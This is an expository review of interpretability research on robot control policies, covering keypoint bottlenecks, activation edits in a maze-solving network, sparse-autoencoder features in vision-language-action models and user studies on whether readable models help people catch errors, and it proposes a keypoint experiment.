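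*ReKep* (2024) describes a robot that plans its movements from tracked keypoints by optimisation, without a learned policy. The paper also reports a manual review of the robot's failed runs (61 of 140, going by the published success rates), which traced the errors to parts of the system. The point tracker caused the largest share, mostly because objects often blocked one another from view.

*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows the tracked keypoints on failed runs of Point Policy, another group's system. Some points started in the wrong place. Others drifted after the robot put an object into a box, out of the camera's view, and the policy kept receiving their meaningless coordinates. Xiao and colleagues say these errors help explain why Point Policy never completed a task with several blocks.

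Drift is a plausible explanation, but the researchers show only failed runs. The same drift may occur in successful runs, and AMPLIFY, a system that uses a different representation, also scored zero on the task. A simulator could settle the question because it provides each block's true position. The researchers could replace the drifting coordinates with the true ones and run the same policy again. If the policy then succeeds, the tracker caused the failures.

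*Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026) added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 pixels to the keypoints, which lowered a surgical robot's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent. This shows that the policy tolerates jitter, which is a milder fault than a tracker settling on the wrong object.

A failure traced to the tracker is still hard to explain, because the tracker and the model that computes the descriptors are both large networks whose internal numbers have no assigned meaning. A person can check a point against the picture without understanding either network, but can't easily predict which new object or angle will cause an error.

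### What the coordinates leave out

Some tasks depend on properties that keypoints don't record, such as whether toast has browned, a towel is wet or a lamp is on. Colour is less of a problem when it only identifies an object. If someone marks a red block and a green block in the reference picture, the policy can send each one to its own tray. The vision model has to tell the colours apart, so anyone who wants to know how the robot recognises red has to study that model.

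A policy could also use the camera images alongside the keypoints. *Bridging Perception and Action* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two-armed robots. Policies with images alone succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time on average, and adding keypoints chosen by a vision-language model raised this to 58 per cent. A policy that combined object boxes, planned grasps, and two-dimensional and depth-aware paths for the arm reached 69.6 per cent.

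The most useful kind of added spatial information varied with the task, even when the simulator supplied perfect values. For fitting a peg into a block, paths with depth gave 97 per cent and object boxes gave 85. For assembling several blocks, planned grasps gave 67 per cent and paths without depth gave 45. The test did not include keypoints, but it shows that accurate spatial information can still be the wrong kind for a task.

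Yang and colleagues also measured how closely each policy followed the extra information and how well the policy coped with errors in that information. After training that rewarded following it more closely, the combined policy kept 80 per cent of its success rate under added noise, down from 86 per cent. In a simpler design, the share fell from 75 to 51 per cent. A policy that also sees images can partly make up for a misplaced box or point, but it can also ignore a correct one, and someone who sees only the box or point could not tell which it had done.

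## Location channels found in a network that was not built to have them

The networks described so far produce coordinates because an engineer gave them a layer or a tracker for that purpose. Ordinary networks can develop codes for location without either. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found such codes in a network that another group had already trained to solve mazes. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and nothing in its design requires any layer to reduce a map to a point.

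### Cheese in the top right corner

The network controls a mouse in a maze and earns a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it where it is. It was trained on 100,000 random mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The mouse would have taken nearly the same route whether it was heading for the cheese or the top-right corner, so the reward did little to favour one habit over the other.

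When the cheese can be anywhere, the two habits can lead the mouse to different places. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually share a stretch and then split at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with such a fork and with the cheese outside its usual block, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. In many of the other mazes, it went towards the corner.

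A formula using three distances correctly predicted the mouse's choice in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent, while removing either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, where it had always been during training. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

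### Eleven channels out of 128

About halfway through the network, one layer outputs 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers compared the maps for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In channel 55, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. They checked the other channels by eye and found ten more that did the same.

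A map can follow the cheese without affecting the mouse. To test for an effect, the researchers replaced the 11 maps with maps computed from another maze and ran the later layers as usual. The mouse should then behave as before if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and as though the cheese had moved if it was not. Unlike the shuffle test on the Nanyang policies, this swap leaves most of the later layers' input intact.

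Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The 40 per cent rate is substantial, because moving the cheese often leaves the best turn at a fork unchanged. The 11 per cent rate means that the maps also carry something other than the cheese's location that affects the mouse.

In a clearer test, the researchers replaced maps in 30 mazes and measured how much the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed on average across all open squares.

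| Maps replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

With the cheese-tracking channels, about 70 per cent of the average disturbance remained when the cheese's location had not changed. Mini and colleagues admit that this result is weaker than they expected. They point out that an average can hide large changes at a few important squares, which is plausible because most squares in a maze are corridors with only one sensible move. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that these channels carry only the cheese's location. In a location bottleneck we would call that leakage, but this network was not designed to keep other information out of these channels.

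### Moving the mouse with one activation

The researchers then edited channel 55 by hand. They picked a square in the maze, found the matching cell in the 16 by 16 map, and set that one activation to 5.5, leaving the other 32,767 activations unchanged. In several mazes the mouse ignored the real cheese and walked to the chosen square, but in others it did not go there.

To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and scored the shortest path to it. If the path has $n$ steps and $p_i$ is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at step $i$, the score is

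$$P = \sqrt[n]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n}$$

The root stops long paths from scoring badly just for being long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

A score of 0.647 can correspond to a success rate far below 65 per cent. If the mouse makes the right move 95 per cent of the time at nine steps of a ten-step path, but only 2 per cent of the time at the other step, a fork, the score is still 0.65, although the mouse walks straight to the target only about once in 80 attempts. Removing the cheese also made the test easier, because there was no real cheese to counteract the edit.

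Putting actual cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

The mouse was easiest to send to places it was already fairly likely to visit. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route from its starting point at the bottom left to the top right corner. When the researchers copied maps from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. But editing seven of the channels together raised the score at every distance from that route, so the edits did more than exaggerate an existing habit.

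### Registering the cheese and pursuing it

In those failed attempts, the 11 maps marked the cheese at the bottom right while the mouse headed for the top right. Someone who inspected only channel 55 would have known where the network registered the cheese but wrongly predicted where the mouse was going.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. It seems at least as likely that the channels record where the cheese is, and that later layers determine what the mouse does.

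Another of their experiments also suggests that the network records where the cheese is. They computed the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector during a run made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. In some mazes, but not all, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector, however, did not make the mouse any more likely to seek the cheese. This makes sense if the vector records that there is cheese on a particular square, because adding it a second time gives the later layers no new information. If it instead measured how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, we would expect adding it to change the mouse's behavior, unless the attraction was already at its maximum. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of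 the original position.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network, studied the last convolutional layer, where many channels act as instructions to go up, down, left or right. When the cheese was in its usual block, these channels gave directions to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, they often gave directions to the top right instead. So the network can represent the cheese's location correctly in its middle layers and still produce directions to the corner.

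A location bottleneck has the same gap. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player usually has to run from the ghosts but can chase them for a few seconds after eating a power pellet. A keypoint on a ghost looks the same in both situations. A policy that tends to go up and to the right may not need a keypoint for that goal, because the tendency can be stored in the weights of its later layers. Drawing the keypoints would then mark the cheese correctly but not show where the mouse was heading.

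Editing activations is more informative here than plotting them, because it shows how the later layers use a location. Moving the activation in channel 55 often changed where the mouse went, which is evidence that the later layers use the activated location as a destination. This evidence covers only the kinds of maze the researchers tested.

### Searching for a location or building it in

The post hoc approach doesn't restrict the network, so the network's maps can show two pieces of cheese or none, which a keypoint cannot. But this freedom makes an edit harder to interpret. When the researchers marked a new place in channel 55, they did not erase the patch at the real cheese, and ten other channels still marked the real cheese. The later layers therefore received contradictory maps. If an edit failed, it might be because the network does not respond to cheese in that part of the maze, or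 because the other channels outweighed the change.

Changing a keypoint's coordinates completely replaces the location it records, but other keypoints may still record the old one. In the bottle task of Levine and colleagues, for example, several keypoints lay on the same bottle. Networks built to have location channels can therefore be redundant too, but an engineer with 32 keypoints has a complete list, so she can move all the points on the bottle together and know that she has missed none. Mini and colleagues had no such list. They could tell that their network had more cheese-tracking circuits, but not where those circuits were.

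Their search also depended on knowing to look for the cheese and on people recognising a bright patch that follows it. It would have missed the cheese's column number if the network had stored it as a pattern spread over 40 channels. A person can look through 128 maps, but the largest robot policies have too many for that.

### Features inside vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's own readings, and outputs movements. Developers start from a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots. Two examples are OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, and π0.5, with 3 billion, neither of which has a location bottleneck.

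In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked out which words each neuron pushes the model towards. They grouped neurons around ideas such as "slow" or "up", then fixed the activations of a whole group during a run. In simulation with OpenVLA, fixing the "fast" groups produced movements about 28 per cent larger on average than fixing the "slow" groups.

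In tests of π0-FAST on a real robot arm, editing the "low" group of neurons gave the lowest paths and editing the "slow" group gave the smallest predicted movements, but the results for "high" and "fast" were much like those with no edit. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unedited prediction, so the "slow" result applies only to the movements the model predicted. Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix different behaviours, such as moving slowly out of care and moving slowly because the arm is stuck. They also found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

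More recent studies mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Unlike the similarly named spatial autoencoder, it has no keypoints. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied one to robot policies in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They found features for kinds of movement and for the meaning of objects, but also features tied to single training episodes. Training on small sets of recordings made this memorisation worse.

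### Features that break everything or nothing

If a feature stood for one thing, switching it off should spoil that one thing. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tried this. They picked features whose activity changes at key moments in a task, such as a grasp, and set them to zero one at a time. These are success rates in simulation, averaged over the chosen features:

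| Part of the model | No edit | Chosen feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, part that generates movements, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The chosen features in the last row clearly matter, but we learn little about what a feature represents when it ruins every attempt. For OpenVLA and the movement part of π0.5, features chosen for one task damaged other tasks about as much as that one. Jin and colleagues suspect that such features contribute to movements common to many tasks.

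Gentler edits were more informative. Amplifying one feature by half made the simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and amplifying another in a second task added 7.2 cm. The robot still succeeded in all 50 attempts. However, one of these two features came from the random sample, so its effect can't be credited to the method for choosing features. On a real robot, suppressing features moved the arm further from the coloured chips it was supposed to approach, but the researchers could not reliably choose which colour it went to. They also say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

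The sparse autoencoder can itself cause failures. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, it reproduced 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations, but when Jin and colleagues ran the model on the reconstructed activations, without changing any feature, its success rate was zero. As with the lego controllers of 2015, accurate reconstruction did not guarantee useful control.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report redundancy like that in the maze network. Depending on the model, switching off a single feature had no effect on 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried.

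### Where the objects are and where the arm will go

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are particularly ill-suited to representing position. Each feature's strength is a single number, so the autoencoder tends to split a continuous quantity over several features that each cover part of its range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests features made of three numbers that switch on and off together. In π0.5, one such feature varied with the position of the robot's hand, although the model receives only joint angles. The evidence is a plot of a single run. The feature was mostly active at image positions that the model did not otherwise use.

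The researchers also tested locations by redirecting the arm. They put two objects at opposite ends of a table, asked for one, and edited features until the first predicted movements went towards the other. They did this at three places in the model.

| Place edited | Three-number features needed | Ordinary features needed |
|---|---|---|
| The object's name, early layer | 2.15 | 3.50 |
| Image patches, middle layer | 20.40 | 36.25 |
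| Final position before the output, late layer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle layer, where the model represents what is on the table, the information was spread over many features, much as it was in the maze network. In the late layer, changing a single three-number feature on new scenes reproduced 99.7 per cent of the effect of replacing the activations completely, and changing a single ordinary feature reproduced 98.2 per cent.

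That late feature is closer to what an inspector wants, since it concerns where the arm is about to reach, not just where objects lie. But the researchers tested it only on the first predicted movements. They say that steering a whole run this way would require an edit that adapts as the robot and the scene change. For whole runs, they edited the object's name instead. With three-number features, the robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 75.0 per cent for ordinary features. However, when the researchers edited the image patches, edits with three-number features carried over to new scenes less well than edits with ordinary features.

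### Information that a model has and doesn't use

Grant and colleagues found that vision-language-action models can also register an instruction without following it. In each of five models, a simple classifier could read the type of instruction from the late layers with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet one model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 96 per cent of the time with a blank instruction when the scene made the task obvious. Another, π0.5, did a task in 29 of 30 attempts when told *not* to do it. In scenes that allowed several tasks, however, a blank instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent. Whether the models used the instruction therefore depended on the scene, much as the mouse's pursuit of the cheese depended on the maze.

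The same researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it faced another. In 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with only 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA. In tests with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording, and the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials. Grant and colleagues conclude that such models tie their movements to fixed coordinates rather than to the object.

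The experiment doesn't establish that, because the insertion overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's movements, at every time step, which left little computation before the output. Even a policy that followed objects perfectly would repeat its old movements after such an insertion. Without the insertion, the same arm went to the object in its new position. Grant and colleagues also cite a benchmark that supports the conclusion, on which π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time after small changes in the objects' positions. A more direct test would change only the features that encode the object's position, as in the maze study, and let the layers that generate the movement respond.

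## Whether readable models help people predict and catch errors

The practical case for a location bottleneck depends on people being able to look at the keypoints, predict what the robot will do, and notice when it is about to go wrong. A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that tested this by showing people a model's keypoints.

The closest robot study is *GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026). Its policy predicts keypoints from camera images, and a user can correct them once, by clicking on the first frame. In three simulated tasks, corrections raised success rates by about 15 to 30 percentage points when objects stood in unfamiliar places or the tabletop had a distracting pattern. These results show how much a correct click helps the robot, but not how often a user would notice that one was needed. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*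 (2026) showed people 11 keypoints, but these marked a robot hand they were steering themselves.

Studies of other readable models measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot is reaching for a mug. A person can simulate the robot's policy if she can predict where the gripper will close. She catches an error if she realises that the gripper will miss the mug. She trusts the policy if she lets the robot continue, whether or not she should.

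### Apartment prices and visible weights

In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model that added up either two weighted features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw a black box. The two models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

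The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups, one of which had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, participants with a model evaluated 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the model's two weights were the best at predicting its output, and those who saw eight weights were the worst, behind people who saw none.

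The last apartment was a test of whether people would catch an error. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price estimate. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated estimate than those with the black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment they did report slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so stated trust and actual reliance can differ. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured reliance by how far someone moved towards the model's price:

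$$w = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million scores 0.5. Again, the two presentations did not differ significantly.

In that experiment, seeing the weights did not make people worse at catching errors. Participants had priced every apartment before they saw the model, which may have helped them notice the unusual ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people in the earlier experiments. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, a warning about the unusual mix of rooms removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights, which supports this explanation.

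Keypoints drawn on an image are more like the black box than the visible model. Every participant could see the apartment's features, but only some could see how the model used them. Drawn keypoints likewise show what goes into a policy but not the weights that turn it into movement, so the improvement in people's ability to simulate the model may not carry over to keypoints.

A person could read the weights of the 2015 linear controllers, but the rice task had 84 weights at every time step. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 1,000 people, who became less accurate at working out a model's answers as the number of operations rose.

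The distraction effect could well occur here too, since 32 moving dots might draw attention away from an obstacle that has no dot on it. But the apartment study didn't test whether people notice a wrong input, because the features it displayed were always correct. A misplaced keypoint is a wrong input, and a drawing should reveal that kind of error best.

### Bird classifiers and convincing explanations

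In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether visual explanations help people tell a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly on bird species, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

Grad-CAM draws a heatmap of the image regions that influenced an ordinary network's prediction. The other three methods are classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions, ProtoPNet compares regions with patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree makes such comparisons one after another in a decision tree.

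In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The gap below is how much more often they believed correct predictions than incorrect ones, in percentage points. It would be 100 for someone who judged every prediction accurately and zero for someone who believed them all.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed incorrect predictions | Gap (points) |
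|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

So people caught fewer than half of the errors with every method, including the three designed to be interpretable.

Predicting a model's choice was also harder than its design might suggest. BagNet chooses the species whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so a viewer could in principle identify its choice by comparing the four heatmaps. Participants did so 50.4 per cent of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

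Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even incorrect predictions. Their participants did believe many incorrect predictions, but no group judged predictions without an explanation, so people may simply assume that a model is usually right. They left that group out because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging. But the group would have shown how often people say "correct" by default.

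*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the scores that prototype models use and sorted the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these models work. Kim and colleagues also had participants judge only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's explanation, because the full version overwhelmed people in pilot tests. *HIVE*'s results therefore apply to simplified versions of the explanations.

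A robot builder might argue, with some reason, that the low scores may not apply directly to keypoints. Participants' ratings of how alike two patches looked were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's own scores, with a correlation of 0.06, but it is much easier to judge whether a dot lies on a mug. Accurate location also matters a great deal to a robot that has to reach a keypoint, whereas a well-placed heatmap is little help in identifying a bird's species.

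People's readiness to believe a readable model is more likely to carry over to location bottlenecks. A dot on the mug looks reassuring even if the policy is about to send the gripper past the mug.

### Correcting a model's intermediate readings

Concept bottleneck models are more similar to keypoints, because people can see an intermediate output that may be wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 363 people who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 who classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

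| What participants received | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the answer did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer. In the apartment study, by contrast, seeing more of the model made people worse at correcting it. Bogani and colleagues displayed readings that could be wrong, which gave people something to check. However, each person saw only two of the model's mistakes, and the bird study found no significant improvement of this kind.

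The bird results are still the better guide to keypoints, because people can see whether a chest is striped, just as they can see where a dot is. People who could change the concepts changed 33 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. About a third of them never changed anything. If the 33 per cent includes those people, the rest changed about half of the wrong concepts.

Leaving out people who never changed a concept raised accuracy on birds to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for those who saw only the answer. But the people who used the controls may have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues argue that attentiveness is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

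Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups that had a model. Participants who changed concepts rated the model lower on one of eight questions, the one about whether it could outperform a novice. The study did not test whether people could predict the model's answers.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 12 dermatology specialists and 104 people playing blackjack, and measured trust by how often they agreed with the model. Specialists who changed no concepts agreed with it 81.8 per cent of the time, although it was right on only 70 per cent of the images. When specialists did change concepts, they agreed with its original answer 65.6 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues take this rate, which is closer to the model's accuracy, as a sign of better-calibrated trust,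 but it doesn't show that the specialists disagreed with the model when it was wrong. Their own accuracy was almost the same with changes (78.6 per cent) as without (78.0 per cent).

Showing people the model's concepts improved their blackjack play, but letting them change the concepts gave no significant further gain. Corrections often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate.

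The same could happen with keypoints. If a keypoint has always sat three columns to the right of a block, the policy learns to correct for that offset, and a user who drags the keypoint onto the block's centre will make the arm miss. Murooka and colleagues reduce this risk by training their keypoints on positions that people marked.

### Foreseeing what an agent will do

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to work out which goal a game-playing agent was pursuing, such as eating dots or losing a life. They were right 22.5 per cent of the time with SARFA, a kind of saliency map, and 28.7 per cent with a description of the agent's best next action. These were the two lowest scores among the explanations tested. Keypoints may well be similarly poor at helping people identify an agent's goal. In the maze network, the location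 of the cheese was easy to read off the activation maps, but knowing it wasn't enough to predict whether the mouse would go there.

Practice may help people predict a model's behavior more than a better picture of the model does. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the rules followed by two simulated robots on small grids and asked them to predict the robots' paths. The results suggest that people remember a policy better if they also see incorrect movements and explain their own reasoning aloud. This evidence is about predicting behavior, and the robots had no readable layer.

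People also seem to find missing information harder to notice than incorrect information. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read a model's step-by-step reasoning, some of which contained errors. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, and participants who missed an error trusted the model about as much as when its reasoning was sound. A viewer can see a keypoint that has slipped onto the table, but if no keypoint marks the handle that the robot needs, the screen shows no sign of the error.

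Participants in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) generally rated every type of information about a robot as useful, so asking people whether they find keypoints useful would not be enough to show whether keypoints help them predict and catch errors.

### An experiment with keypoints

A direct test could use a simulated arm that tries to pick up a mug from a cluttered table. Its policy would receive only four keypoints and the arm's own readings. Each participant would watch the same 40 clips, which stop before the gripper reaches the mug. After the clip ends, the robot succeeds in 20 cases, fails in ten because a keypoint has slipped off its object, and fails in the other ten even though every keypoint is in place. Researchers could sort the failures by comparing the keypoints with the simulator's record of true positions.

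Four groups would see the clips in different forms:

| Group | What appears on the video |
|---|---|
| Plain video | Nothing |
| Object markers | Dots at the true positions of the objects |
| Keypoints | Dots at the coordinates the policy received |
| Keypoints with practice | The same dots, after practice at dragging them and watching the arm's path change |

The object markers are a necessary control because any dots might help people by pointing out the important objects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. In a common test of whether people understand a network's visual features, participants beat chance even when the example images gave little information about the feature. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of two networks.

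All groups would first see practice clips with their outcomes, including failures. Only the last group could drag keypoints, and only during practice, since seeing the path during the test would reveal the answer.

For each clip, participants would click where they expect the gripper to close. The distance between the click and the true location would measure simulation, much like the next-action test proposed in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Participants would then choose whether to stop the robot, earning a small payment for each failure they stop and each success they allow. The share of all runs they allow would measure trust.

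A person's error-catching score is the share of failing runs they stop minus the share of successful runs they stop. Someone who stops 70 per cent of the failures and 30 per cent of the successes scores 40 points, while someone who stops every run scores zero. The score is calculated the same way as the gap in the *HIVE* table. If people's scores vary as much as they did in the ProtoTree study, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take about 145 people in each, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

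Failures with a slipped keypoint need separate scores from failures with every keypoint in place, because averaging them could hide a benefit in one and a harm in the other. When a keypoint has slipped, the keypoint group should stop more failures than the plain-video and object-marker groups. When every keypoint is in place, the dots may reassure people, who could then stop fewer failures than those watching plain video. Repeating the test with 32 keypoints would show whether any benefit remains when there are too many dots to follow.
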